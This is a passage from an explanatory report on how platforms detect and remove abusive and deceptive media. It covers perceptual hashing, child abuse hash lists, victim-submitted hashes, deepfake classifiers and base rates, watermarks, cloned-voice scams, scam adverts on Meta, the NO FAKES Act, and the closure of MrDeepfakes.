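A host that has removed a file can stop most later uploads of it by comparing every new upload with a list of banned files. Companies have done this with child abuse images for more than 15 years. The comparison needs a known file, so it could stop other users from reposting Ron's old videos of Joanne Chew, but it couldn't recognise a new one. Tools for detecting new fakes make many more mistakes.

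### From a picture to a match

Hosts compare hashes, short codes computed from files, so they don't need to keep a library of illegal pictures. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025), on detecting child abuse in private messages, describes two kinds of hash.

An exact hash is a code that identifies one precise file. Changing a single pixel produces a completely different code. False matches are therefore very rare, but the method fails when a phone or website saves the picture at a slightly lower quality.

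A perceptual hash depends on what the picture looks like, so a small edit changes only a few digits of the code. To compare two pictures, software counts the positions at which their codes differ. If the count is at or below a chosen threshold, it treats them as the same picture. Here is an example with codes of eight bits, each a 0 or a 1:

| Picture | Code | Bits that differ from the banned picture |
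|---|---|---|
| Banned picture | 10110010 | 0 |
| Same picture, saved at lower quality | 10110110 | 1 |
| Unrelated picture | 00101011 | 4 |

With a threshold of one bit, the lower-quality copy matches and the unrelated picture doesn't. But eight bits allow only 256 codes, and nine of those are within one bit of the banned picture's code. If codes were spread evenly, about 3.5% of unrelated pictures would match by accident.

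Real systems use much longer codes. PDQ, which Meta released for anyone to use in 2019, produces 256 bits. The documentation of one version, on the software index pkg.go.dev, lists the steps:

1. Shrink the picture to at most 512 by 512 pixels.
2. Convert it to shades of grey.
3. Smooth it and reduce it to a grid of 64 by 64 brightness values.
4. Describe that grid as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, using a method called the discrete cosine transform, and keep only 256 of the coarsest.
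5. Write a 1 for each pattern that is stronger than the median and a 0 for each of the others.

According to the same documentation, two pictures match under PDQ's recommended threshold if their codes differ in 31 bits or fewer, about 12% of the total.

These steps explain why some edits affect matching more than others. Resizing has little effect, since the software shrinks every picture anyway. Compression mostly alters fine detail, which the fourth step discards. Cropping is harder to handle because it moves the rest of the picture to a different part of the grid. It may change a few bits or a great many, depending on how much is cut.

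*Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques* (2022) measured such differences for PDQ and several other methods on about a million images. A compressed copy's PDQ code differed from the original's by 0.94% on average, or two to three of its 256 bits. The codes of unrelated images differed by half their bits on average. Even the closest unrelated pair in the compression test differed by 64 bits, twice the recommended threshold, so accidental matches should be very rare.

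Missed copies are a bigger problem. The worst compressed copy in the test differed from its original by about 114 bits, so PDQ would not have matched it. PDQ also performed much worse on some other simple edits, and people who deliberately alter a file can lower PDQ's accuracy further. A host can catch more altered copies by raising the threshold, but more innocent pictures will also match.

### The lists of child abuse images

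Microsoft's PhotoDNA is the most widely used matching tool. According to the European Commission, testing suggests it produces at most one false match in 50 billion.

Companies report higher error rates from actual use, but these rates measure something different. In the data Google gave the Commission for 2024, human reviewers rejected 10 of the 1,834 items that hash matching had flagged, or 0.54%. That is the share of flags that were wrong, while the PhotoDNA figure is how often an innocent picture gets flagged. A flag can also be wrong even when the software works perfectly, because someone put the wrong picture on the list.

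Meta's error rate for the same year was even lower, at 0.12%. Meta acted on 1.5 million items and restored about 1,800 after users appealed. This count leaves out mistakes that users did not challenge, and people accused of sharing child abuse images may be reluctant to appeal.

At the end of 2025, NCMEC, the US child protection centre, was sharing 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies. Its analysts check each file at least three times before listing it, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*. The IWF, the British hotline, has 3.2 million hashes on its list, according to its *All-time hash data*, and its *Annual Report 2025* counts 317,101 images and videos added that year.

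Hash lists catch many repeat uploads. Of the 29.4 million images that companies sent NCMEC in 2025, 13.9 million were unique and 15.5 million were repeats, which a hash list can find. Of the 26.3 million videos, 19 million were repeats. When a host finds a file at upload, nobody else on that service sees it. By contrast, the 172,000 removal notices that NCMEC sent in 2025 took an average of 2.6 days to get material removed.

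But the repeats also show that people keep uploading these files. Images of one child have circulated for 20 years and appeared more than 1.4 million times in the files sent to NCMEC. Blocking an upload doesn't delete the copy on the uploader's computer, and many hosts don't check uploads. Offenders in the forums that Barker and colleagues studied were already directing each other to those hosts.

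Nobody knows what share of abuse images matching catches, because nobody knows how many it misses. An interruption in Europe gives some idea of how much would go unnoticed without automated detection. In December 2020, a change in EU privacy law left messaging services without a clear legal basis for scanning. Reports concerning the EU then fell by about 58%, according to NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights*. The abuse itself is very unlikely to have fallen by nearly that much. The EU created a temporary exemption in 2021, which lapsed on 3 April 2026.

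Matching is harder to organise for video because companies use incompatible kinds of hash, so a company can't use a list made in another format. The Tech Coalition's *Building bridges between hash systems to combat CSAM* describes an industry project that recomputes the hashes of known videos in several formats. It has processed more than 784,000 videos, over half of them in 2025. Until then, some known abuse videos were presumably getting past large platforms only because their hashes were in the wrong format.

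### Lists that victims can add to

Two services let people add hashes of their own intimate images to a list. StopNCII.org, run by the British charity SWGfL, is for adults. The victim selects the picture on her phone or computer, which calculates the hash, so the picture itself never leaves the device. Participating companies compare the hash with what their users upload. If they find a match, they check whether the picture breaks their rules before removing it, according to the UK Safer Internet Centre's *StopNCII.org Marks Major Milestone in the Fight Against Non-Consensual Intimate Image Abuse*.

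NCMEC's Take It Down service does the same for sexual images taken before the person turned 18. It shares a name with the Take It Down Act but is older and voluntary.

| List | Material | Size | Who checks a file before listing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCMEC | Child abuse images and videos | 12.1 million hashes | NCMEC's analysts |
| IWF | Child abuse images and videos | 3.2 million hashes | The IWF's analysts |
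| StopNCII.org | Intimate images of adults | 2 million images | Nobody |
| Take It Down service | Sexual images of people under 18 | 273,000 files submitted in 2025 | Nobody |

The UK Safer Internet Centre's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online* (2025) reports that StopNCII.org's list almost doubled in the year to November 2025, and that Bluesky had joined Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Reddit and Pornhub in taking part. The two million images it describes as protected are the images on the list, and it does not report how many uploads companies blocked. Many of the listed images may never have been online, since people can add a picture that a former partner has only threatened to share.

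In one of the few published figures on matches, Microsoft reported in 2024 that it had acted on 268,899 images in Bing's image search after comparing results with StopNCII.org's list. That is a large number for one service, although a single listed picture can account for many search results.

Letting victims create the hash protects their privacy, but it means nobody has checked the picture. Ofcom, the British regulator, calls such a code an "unverified hash" in its *Draft amendments to Illegal Content Codes of Practice for search services*. Someone could add the hash of an embarrassing but lawful photo of a politician, and the software would match it as reliably as a stolen nude. Ofcom's *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review* (2026) therefore recommends more human checking when a company uses unverified hashes or a loose matching threshold. It accepts less checking when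 the company has good reason to trust its matches and delay would hurt the victim. Companies should also review some of what the software missed, such as images that users reported later.

A voluntary list does nothing on a site that ignores it, and deepfake sites have little reason to join. Britain is now pushing companies to take part. Ofcom's *Statement* (2026), published on 18 May, recommends that certain services use hash matching for intimate images, with a database at least as good as StopNCII.org's. According to SWGfL, platforms should have had measures in place by 30 September. Those that don't use hash matching must be able to show that their own methods work. In November, Ofcom also extended its rules on matching child abuse images to more sites, including pornography services, according to the IWF's *Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery*.

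Even if every host took part, the victim would still need a copy of each file. STV News' *Ofcom's push to tackle intimate image abuse falls short, survivors say* quotes Zoe, a campaigner who works with women who learned only later that someone might have filmed them while they were drugged. These women have no file to hash and end up searching the internet for pictures of their own abuse. Deepfake victims are often in the same position. To list everything in Ron's biggest album, Chew would have had to save more than 2,000 items to her own device.

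### One video, 1.5 million copies

The best-known test of matching against mass re-uploads began on 15 March 2019, when a gunman in Christchurch, New Zealand, broadcast his attack on Muslim worshippers live on Facebook. Facebook reported removing about 1.5 million copies of the video in the first 24 hours and blocking more than 1.2 million of those at upload.

Facebook's software blocked about 80% of the 1.5 million copies that the company found, but up to 300,000 still got onto the site. The true success rate was lower, because Facebook didn't find every copy. Blocking them was difficult partly because people uploaded more than 800 visibly different versions, by Facebook's count. Each version that the software failed to recognise had to be added to the list separately.

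In some ways this was an easy case. Facebook had the original video, nobody at the company doubted that it should come down, and the case had worldwide attention. A fake of a private person would get far less attention from a platform's staff, but far fewer people would be determined to upload it again, so a much less intensive effort might stop most of the copies.

YouTube runs a larger and more routine system called Content ID. Copyright owners give YouTube reference copies of their films and music, and software compares every new video with those copies. When it finds a match, the owner can block the video, leave it up and collect statistics, or take the advertising revenue. YouTube reported more than 2.2 billion Content ID claims in 2024. Owners chose the revenue in over 90% of cases, so most claims left the video up. Some claims are wrong, and uploaders can dispute them.

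Content ID shows that a company can check an enormous number of uploads against a list of known files. But it works only on YouTube and is open only to copyright owners with a large amount of material to protect, which rules out most deepfake victims.

### New fakes have no listed original

A newly generated image isn't on any of these lists, and the American duty to remove identical copies doesn't cover it either. Image generators usually start from random noise, so the same request produces a different picture each time, and a user can make any number of fakes from one photograph of a person. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* points out that victims could find it hard to keep up, because they have to request removal themselves.

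The limit applies to the first appearance of each image. Once someone has found and listed a fake, software can match it as easily as a real photograph. Matching is useful when a few fakes spread widely, as the pictures of Taylor Swift did, but much less useful when someone like Ron keeps making new ones.

Nudify tools may be a partial exception. They often leave the source photo's face and background unchanged, so two fakes made from the same photo can resemble each other closely enough for a loose match. Listing the source photo as well could lead a platform to block the victim's own profile picture.

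The IWF, a child protection organisation, identified 6,310 AI-generated images of child sexual abuse in the first half of 2026, according to *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026). *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF found 4,512 in the whole of 2025. The monthly rate was therefore 2.8 times as high in 2026, so the 40% rise that newspapers reported understates the increase. These figures exclude videos, according to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми* (2026), and the number of videos is also growing.

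The 4,512 images from 2025 are still a small number, equivalent to about 1.4% of what the IWF added to its hash list that year. But the count depends on where analysts look and whether they can tell that an image is AI-generated. In an earlier study cited by the European Commission, the IWF found more than 20,000 AI-generated images posted to a single dark-web forum in one month, though most were not criminal.

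NCMEC's numbers need more care. It received 1.5 million reports in 2025 with some connection to generative AI, a figure that is easy to mistake for 1.5 million fake images. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) breaks it down:

| Type of report | Number in 2025 |
|---|---|
| From Amazon's AI services, with no information that anyone could act on | 1.1 million |
| Users altering abuse files with AI tools, without a text prompt | More than 145,000 |
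| Some AI connection, but too little detail to tell what it was | More than 133,000 |
| Users trying to generate abuse images from uploads and text prompts | More than 30,000 |
| Abuse images found in AI training data | More than 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated abuse images | More than 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as grooming by chat | 3,000 |

The Amazon reports concerned suspected abuse images in training data, most of which would have been ordinary photographs collected from the web. NCMEC's staff have examined and classified more than 158,000 files as AI-generated abuse since 2023, which is a better measure of generated material.

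Children are also reporting fakes of themselves. Report Remove, a British service for people under 18, received 397 reports of suspected fake or altered images in 2025 and already 420 in 2026. IWF analysts confirmed that 268 of the reports up to the end of June 2026 involved illegal images, compared with 221 in all of 2025, according to the CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of these images may not be AI-generated, because the category includes ordinary photo editing. Once a child has reported such an image, its hash can be added to a list, but until then a host can find it only with a tool other than hash matching.

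### Classifiers and the base rate

A classifier is a program trained on many examples to sort images into categories, such as "nude" and "not nude". It can flag a picture nobody has seen before. Several organisations offer classifiers for child abuse images, among them Google and Thorn, an American non-profit that makes detection software.

Classifiers are less precise than hash matching. The French social app Yubo told the European Commission that moderators took no action on 13% of the cases its software flagged in 2024, down from 20% the year before. Most of Yubo's cases involved adults approaching children in messages, so the figure is only a rough guide to how precise classifiers are on images. Still, 13% is about 24 times the error rate Google reported for hash matching.

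Even a classifier that is almost always right can produce mostly false alarms if what it detects is rare. Suppose users upload 100 million pictures to a platform, and 1,000 are intimate deepfakes. A classifier that catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags one in every 10,000 other pictures would flag 900 fakes and about 10,000 pictures that are not.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
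| Deepfakes | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Other pictures | About 10,000 | About 99,989,000 | 99,999,000 |

Only 900 of the roughly 10,900 flagged pictures are fakes. If the platform deleted everything the classifier flagged, it would remove eleven innocent pictures for every fake. For even half the flags to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 111,000.

One fake per 100,000 uploads is higher than the rates at which companies find child abuse images. Microsoft identified about 26,000 among the 9.6 billion items it processed in 2024, or 2.7 per million. Thorn's *2026 mid year update* (2026) reports 1.4 million suspected abuse files among 1.1 trillion in six months, or 1.3 per million. If deepfakes were as rare as the abuse images in Microsoft's data, the classifier in the example would be right about once in every 42 flags.

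The European Commission's report glosses over this problem. It cites Thorn's claim that its classifier can reach 99% precision, "meaning a 0.1% false positive rate". Precision is the share of flags that are correct, while the false positive rate is the share of innocent files that get flagged. The two figures are consistent only if about one file in ten is abusive. At a 0.1% false positive rate, Thorn's software would have produced about 1.1 billion false flags from the files it processed in the first half of 2026. It flagged far fewer files than that, so companies must be using much stricter settings or checking most files only against hash lists.

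A classifier can be useful even when a high share of its flags are false alarms. In the example, it reduces 100 million pictures to 10,900, few enough for people to review. At one minute each, that would take about 180 hours, a small job for a platform of that size.

The platform could also apply the classifier only where fakes are more common, such as accounts that other users have reported. If 100,000 of the uploads contained 500 of the fakes, the same tool would find 450 of them and raise only about ten false alarms. But it would never examine the other 500 fakes.

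Human review works well for child abuse images, which are illegal regardless of consent. It works less well for images of adults, because a picture doesn't show whether the woman in it consented. This matters less on Facebook and Instagram, which prohibit almost all nudity and can remove the picture without deciding whether she did. On X or a pornography site, where consensual nudity is allowed, a classifier can only flag pictures for someone to ask about consent. The obvious person to ask is the woman herself, but the reviewer would need to know who she is.

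### Searching for a face

Likeness detection software searches new uploads for a person's face rather than for a particular file, so in principle it can find a fake that nobody has reported. It could have alerted Chew to Ron's YouTube channels months before she searched for her own name again.

YouTube has built the most prominent system of this kind. In October 2025 YouTube began opening it to members of its partner programme, who earn money from their videos. To enrol, a creator had to agree to the use of biometric data, show government identification and record a short video of her face. YouTube then listed videos in which her face seemed to appear, and she could ask YouTube to remove any that were altered or generated.

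Unlike a hash list, this can spare a victim from finding each fake herself. But she still has to go through the results, some of which will be genuine clips of her, and YouTube decides whether to remove each video. A better search would not have helped Chew, who had already found the videos when YouTube turned down her complaint.

A woman who has just discovered that a stranger is misusing pictures of her face may also be reluctant to enrol, because she would have to give a company her passport and a high-quality recording of her face. She may be willing to trust YouTube, but few people would send the same things to a pornography site, where most intimate deepfakes are. Most victims are not professional video creators, and opening the service to everyone would mean comparing each new video with millions of faces. As the list grows, more strangers will happen to look like somebody on it.

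A host could build a database of faces from public photographs and search uploads for matches without asking anyone to enrol. But it could then identify almost anyone in any upload, including people with good reasons to stay anonymous. Enrolment avoids this problem but protects only people who know about the risk in advance.

### Marks of origin

A different approach is to have the generator label its own output. Content Credentials, a standard backed by Adobe, Microsoft and others, attaches a signed record to a file, showing which tool made it and any later edits. The signature makes the record hard to forge, but a screenshot doesn't include it, and many websites strip it out when they process an upload. In October 2025 the Washington Post posted an AI-generated video containing such a record on eight large platforms, and only YouTube gave viewers any indication that it was not real.

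A watermark is harder to lose because it is part of the picture. Google's SynthID, for example, slightly changes the pixels of generated images in ways that software can detect but people can't see. Google designed it to survive ordinary compression and resizing, but deliberate alteration can weaken the watermark.

A host can be fairly sure that a watermarked picture came from a particular generator, and the watermark is more reliable evidence of this than a classifier's output. A platform that bans all generated nudity could combine the watermark with a nudity classifier and remove the picture without waiting for a report. The watermark is much less useful on platforms that allow generated pornography, because it doesn't show whether the person depicted consented.

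Labels also do little for many victims. They are most useful against fakes meant to deceive, such as an invented news clip. Visitors to a site that advertises deepfake pornography already know the videos are fake, and an employer who finds one may think less of the woman it depicts even if it is labeled.

A missing watermark doesn't prove whether an image is real or AI-generated, since most genuine photographs don't have one either. Companies that run a generator on their own servers can watermark everything it produces. But anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machine, where they can usually leave out the step that adds the watermark.

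## Does removal work against cloned voices and impersonation scams?

A takedown notice can't stop a phone call that uses a cloned voice, because no website holds a copy to report. Notices work better on songs that use a singer's cloned voice, which streaming services can delete within days, although listeners often upload them again. Scam adverts with a fake celebrity or doctor should be the easiest to stop, since platforms can review an advert before anyone sees it, but platforms also earn money for as long as the advert runs.

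### Phone calls

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in what sounded like President Biden's voice, urging them to save their votes for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had commissioned the recording. The calls displayed the phone number of a well-known local Democrat.

The calls ended before anyone could have sent a takedown notice. Copies later appeared online, mostly because voters and journalists posted them to expose the trick, and deleting those copies would have helped nobody.

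Investigators found the source by tracing the calls. A call often passes through several phone companies, and each knows only which company handed it the call. An industry group asks each one in turn until it reaches the company that served the caller. In this case, that was Lingo Telecom. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American phone companies, fined Kramer $6 million, and Lingo paid $1 million to settle. A New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of criminal charges in 2025.

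In February 2024 the FCC confirmed that its restrictions on calls with artificial voices apply to cloned ones, so callers generally need the recipient's consent. Phone companies must also use digital signatures that show whether a caller has the right to use the number displayed. The phone company Lingo gave the fake Biden calls the highest rating, even though the number was false. Even when companies apply the system properly, it checks only the number, so a fraudster with a genuine number can use any voice.

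Most voice fraud happens in private. For example, a caller who sounds like a grandson asks for bail money, or one who sounds like the boss orders an urgent transfer. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent about $25 million to criminals after a video call with deepfakes of several colleagues.

Financial losses to cloned-voice scams are hard to measure. The FTC counted $2.95 billion in reported losses to impostor scams in 2024, but that total includes scams by text and email. Many victims never report the fraud, and those who do may not know whether the voice was cloned or the caller was a good mimic.

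Banks may have a better chance of stopping the fraud, because the criminal usually needs a payment. British banks have protections that don't depend on anyone proving the voice was fake. The banks check whether the name a customer enters matches the recipient's account, and they can hold a suspicious transfer for up to 72 extra hours. Since October 2024 they have also had to refund most victims of this kind of fraud, up to £85,000. The sending and receiving banks split the cost, which gives the receiving bank a reason to look for criminals among its own customers.

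Takedown can still help a little when the fraud also uses a fake website or social media profile. Removing those could make the next call less convincing, but it won't recover money the victim has already sent.

### Cloned singers

In April 2023 an anonymous musician called Ghostwriter released "Heart on My Sleeve", a new song with vocals that imitated Drake and The Weeknd. It drew more than 600,000 plays on Spotify and millions of views on TikTok. Universal Music Group, which represents both singers, objected, and within days YouTube, TikTok and the main streaming services had removed it. Listeners then uploaded copies to YouTube and other sites, which had to remove them one at a time.

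Universal was unusually lucky that the song opened with a short recorded phrase that the producer Metro Boomin uses as a signature. Universal's copyright notice to YouTube relied on that sample, and without it, its claim would have been much weaker.

Copyright in a recording covers the actual recorded sounds. Section 114 of the US copyright statute lets anyone make a new recording that imitates those sounds, however closely. A recording of an existing song in Drake's cloned voice may infringe the copyright in the melody and lyrics, but if the song is new, Drake's record company may have no copyright claim.

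Some American states protect a person's voice. In 1988 a federal appeals court held that Ford had wronged the singer Bette Midler under California law by hiring someone to imitate her voice in a car advert, even though nobody can copyright a voice. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 gives people a right to their voice and visual likeness, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). These laws are more useful against whoever made the fake than against a platform that hosts it. Federal courts disagree on whether Section 230's exception for intellectual property covers rights created by state law.

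Record companies often get cloned songs removed because streaming services need their music. Like the banks that pursued phishing sites, they have staff who look for fakes and a financial reason to keep complaining. Spotify announced in 2025 that it would allow a cloned voice only with the artist's permission. That rule also covers unsigned singers, but they have much less influence over streaming services.

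Sony Music said in March 2025 that it had removed more than 75,000 deepfakes of its artists. In November 2025, the streaming service Deezer reported receiving more than 50,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, about a third of all new uploads. At that volume, it would be hard for a record company to check every new song. Most generated tracks don't imitate a particular singer, so the two figures can't be used to work out what share of the fakes Sony found.

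Most of these tracks have few listeners. Deezer estimated that they accounted for about 0.5% of plays, and that up to 70% of those plays came from fraudsters using bots to collect royalties. Deezer keeps the tracks it detects out of its recommendations, which may limit their audience about as well as deletion would. Keeping "Heart on My Sleeve" out of recommendations wouldn't have been enough, because people were deliberately looking for it.

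### Adverts with fake celebrities and doctors

Hilary Jones, a doctor who often appears on British television, has featured in fake videos promoting medicines he had never endorsed. He employed someone to find the videos and ask for their removal, but he told the BMJ, a medical journal, in 2024 that they came back the next day under a different name. Removing a single advert achieves little because the advertiser still has the video and can open another account, though Jones's experience alone can't establish how fast such adverts usually return.

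The best evidence of how a platform handles scam adverts comes from internal Meta documents that Reuters obtained. Meta had projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from adverts for scams and banned goods, according to *Internal documents show Meta is earning a fortune*, Gulf Times' reprint of the November 2025 Reuters investigation. Meta staff estimated that users saw 15 billion scam adverts a day. These figures cover all kinds of fraud, including fake shops, and don't separate out the adverts that used deepfakes.

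User reports had little effect. In 2023, users filed more than 100,000 valid reports a week, and Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of them, according to Manual do Usuário's *Facebook and Instagram are paradises for scammers, reveal Meta’s internal documents*. That summary describes them as reports about adverts, but Reuters described them as reports of fraudsters sending messages. The figure is therefore better evidence of how Meta handled fraud reports in general than deepfake adverts in particular.

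Meta was also slow to block advertisers that repeatedly broke its rules. Reuters reported that Meta would flag a small advertiser for financial fraud at least eight times before blocking it, and that some big spenders could collect more than 500 strikes and keep their accounts. Indicator points to a single small company that ran $50 million of adverts that broke Meta's rules.

Meta banned an advertiser only if Meta's software estimated at least a 95% chance of fraud, according to PPC Land's *Meta charged suspected fraudsters premium rates while earning billions from scam ads*. It charged suspicious advertisers below that threshold more for ads. If the software correctly gave each of 100 advertisers a 90% chance of being fraudulent, Meta's rule would let all 100 keep advertising. Banning them would stop 90 fraudsters but also remove ten honest businesses.

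Meta sells advertising space by auction, so charging suspected fraudsters more makes them win less often. Meta said that scam reports fell when it tested the policy, and that its own revenue fell slightly. But when a fraudster does win, people still see the scam and Meta gets paid more for showing it.

*Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads*, an online summary of the investigation, quotes Meta spokesman Andy Stone as saying that the documents "present a selective view". He also said that user reports of scam adverts had fallen by 58% in 18 months, and called the 10% estimate rough and too broad. The fall in reports may well reflect real improvement, but people also stop reporting when nobody responds. Outsiders could test this better by checking a random sample of the adverts that users see.

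Meta's own staff thought the company could do better. Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* reports that staff estimated in May 2025 that Meta's platforms were involved in a third of all successful scams in the United States. In other internal documents, they acknowledged that some competitors were better at removing fraud.

### What payment changes

Meta loses a paying customer when it removes an advert, unlike a free hosting company that deletes a phishing page. Indicator reports that Meta earns about $7 billion a year from "higher risk" scam adverts. At 15 billion views a day, that is roughly $1.28 per thousand views.

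Meta's team for vetting suspicious advertisers had a guideline not to reduce the company's revenue by more than 0.15%, or about $135 million in the first half of 2025, Manual do Usuário reports. At their annual rate, the riskiest scam adverts would have brought in about $3.5 billion over those six months. If the team had followed the guideline strictly, it could have given up only about 4% of that money. According to *Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads*, Meta also expected any fines to reach at most $1 billion, far less than it earned from the adverts.

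But payment also gives a platform more control over adverts than over ordinary posts. It can review an advert before publishing it, and it knows which card or account paid for it. It could also check every advertiser's identity, so that a banned fraudster would need a new identity as well as a new account. Meta already uses facial recognition, a form of likeness detection, to look for famous people's faces in suspicious adverts. This may protect Hilary Jones, but not a local doctor whom Meta hasn't enrolled.

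The law could make it more expensive for platforms to ignore reports. In November 2025 EU negotiators agreed that a platform that leaves up fraudulent content after someone reports it should have to repay banks that refund the victims. Banks would then have a motive to report scams, as well as the staff to do it. In the United States, the Australian mining billionaire Andrew Forrest sued Meta over adverts that used his likeness to promote fake investments. A federal judge allowed the case to proceed in 2024, rejecting Meta's argument that Section 230 blocked it at that stage. Few of the other people whose faces appear in such adverts could afford a similar lawsuit.

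### The NO FAKES Act

The *NO FAKES Act of 2026*, a bill introduced in the U.S. Senate in May, would give everyone, famous or not, a federal right to control realistic computer-generated copies of their voice and appearance. It would cover songs, adverts and political messages as well as sexual images. Universal could have used this right to have "Heart on My Sleeve" removed without finding a sample in it.

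| | Take It Down Act | NO FAKES bill |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes covered | Intimate images | Realistic copies of a voice or likeness |
| Time limit after a valid notice | 48 hours | As soon as feasible |
| Unreported copies already on the service | Reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies | No clear duty |
| Later uploads of the same file | No clear duty | Removal if the fingerprint matches |
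| Who can take a platform to court | FTC | The person shown, or others with rights in the likeness |
| Uploader's right of reply | None in the Act | Notarised counter-notice |

The bill's main advance is that once a platform for user uploads has processed a valid notice, it would have to remove new copies that match a "digital fingerprint" of the reported fake. This is a narrow form of notice-and-staydown. The platform chooses the fingerprinting method, which must be almost certain never to confuse two different files. An exact hash would qualify, even though a slightly altered copy would get past it. Apart from this duty, the bill doesn't require platforms to look for fakes.

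Music streaming services would have the same duty, but only for songs that ordinary users upload. Most tracks reach Spotify through distributors, so the fingerprint rule probably wouldn't cover those tracks. Search engines, website hosts and separate advertising networks could choose whether to register for the bill's notice system. Those that didn't register could still be liable if they knew about an unauthorised fake and didn't remove it.

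Under the bill, a platform that made a good-faith effort to follow the rules could owe $25,000 for each fake, or the impersonated person's actual losses plus related profits if those came to more. A platform that made no such effort could owe $5,000 for every display or copy, up to $750,000 per fake. At $1.28 per thousand views, a scam advert would need almost 20 million views to earn Meta $25,000, so the damages could make these adverts unprofitable if enough people sued. However, the right to sue belongs to the person whose likeness the advert uses. Hilary Jones could sue over a fake of himself, but a pensioner who lost her savings to it could not.

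The bill would also let victims get a subpoena from a court clerk for any information a platform has about the uploader's identity. A subpoena might have helped Joanne Chew find out who Ron was, if he had given YouTube accurate details.

### The free-speech dispute

The bill exempts news, documentaries, commentary, satire and parody, except when the fake is sexually explicit. Critics doubt that this will protect lawful speech, because a platform has to decide whether an exemption applies and risks damages if it leaves the wrong video up. NetChoice, a technology industry group, told Roll Call that the bill would create "a dangerous financial incentive" to remove too much. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects in *Tell Congress* (2026) to adding another takedown system.

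The sponsors have answered some of these objections. Earlier drafts gave uploaders no formal way to contest a removal, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*, but the 2026 bill adds a counter-notice. Anyone who knowingly sends a false notice would owe at least $25,000, and sending a notice without considering the exemptions in good faith would count as knowingly sending a false one. Democratic Senator Chris Coons, who introduced the bill, calls it a "real compromise".

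The counter-notice is still weak. The uploader must provide the same personal details and consent to be sued as in a DMCA counter-notice, and must also sign in front of a notary. Even then, the platform may decide not to restore the video, and if it does, it must wait at least 14 days, by which time a joke about a recent debate would be stale. The bill limits damages for a platform that reasonably believed a video wasn't a digital replica, but that protection doesn't clearly extend to a platform that mistook an unlawful fake for parody. The critics are right that deleting a doubtful video would usually be safer for the platform.

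The bill applies only to highly realistic copies that people can readily identify as a particular person's voice or likeness, so it wouldn't cover a singer who merely writes songs like Drake's. EFF overstates the bill's scope when it says the right covers a person's "general style."

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill by voice vote on 18 June 2026, although four senators raised concerns, mostly about free speech. YouTube, TikTok and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA support it. On 30 September its Republican co-sponsor, Marsha Blackburn, tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reports that Cruz blocked it, citing the AI videos that President Trump shares and satire from sites like The Onion. Blackburn replied that the bill targeted online scams and did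 not threaten free speech.

Cruz's objection blocked the shortcut, but the Senate could still hold an ordinary vote. Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right* suggests that Congress could also add the bill to a larger year-end package, as it has done with other intellectual property laws. The House Judiciary Committee had not acted on its own version when the firm wrote, and the bill does not appear to have become law since.

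### Denmark's proposal

In 2025 Denmark's government proposed a similar right in an amendment to its copyright law. The amendment would let people object to realistic generated imitations of their face, voice or body shared without their consent, except in parody and satire. The government originally planned for the change to take effect on 31 March 2026.

The Danish proposal is shorter than the American bill partly because the Digital Services Act already provides a removal procedure for anything illegal under national law. If Denmark made unauthorised voice clones illegal, a Danish singer could report one through the existing forms without having to find a copyrighted sample in the song.

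## What happens when a site shuts down or ignores notices?

A website that ignores removal notices can still lose its domain name, its search traffic or the companies that keep it online. MrDeepfakes, the best-known site for deepfake pornography, closed in May 2025 after one of those companies stopped serving it. A large collection of fakes disappeared at once, but over the next few months people posted more fakes on other sites than they had before the closure.

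### MrDeepfakes, 2018 to 2025

In February 2018 Reddit banned r/deepfakes, the forum that had given deepfakes their name. *Studying the Online Deepfake Community* (Timmerman, Mehta and colleagues, 2023) reports that MrDeepfakes opened eight days later. The site began as a replacement for the banned forum and became the largest of its kind.

Visitors to MrDeepFakes could watch videos, mostly of celebrities, or pay someone to make a new one. In *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (2024), Han and colleagues found 58 forum posts that gave a price. Prices averaged $87.50 per video and ranged from $1 to $1,500, depending partly on how many pictures of the person's face were available and how soon the buyer wanted the video. Members warned each other about offers below $50 and shared guides to making videos. Some of the people in the videos had no public presence, according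 to CBS News' *AI-generated porn site Mr. Deepfakes shuts down*.

The US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act on 28 April 2025, and MrDeepfakes went offline about a week later. NHPR's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025) quotes a notice in which the site's operators blamed the permanent loss of a "critical service provider" and a loss of data. They said they would not relaunch and that any site claiming to be MrDeepfakes would be fake.

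According to 404 Media's *Mr. Deepfakes, the Biggest Deepfake Porn Site on the Internet*, the operators didn't name the company or explain why it had withdrawn. The timing suggests that the Act played a part, but the president had not yet signed it, and platforms' removal duties were still a year away. Journalists at CBC News and Bellingcat had also been investigating the site, and that month they identified a Canadian pharmacist as a key figure behind it. Losing the data may have mattered as much as losing the provider, because a site with a good backup can usually move to another company.

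The closure of MrDeepfakes did more for the women depicted there than years of notices had. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025) counts the closure as progress against the spread of fakes but notes that they were as easy to make as ever. The people who had made the videos still had their files, their software and other places to post.

### Posting on three other sites

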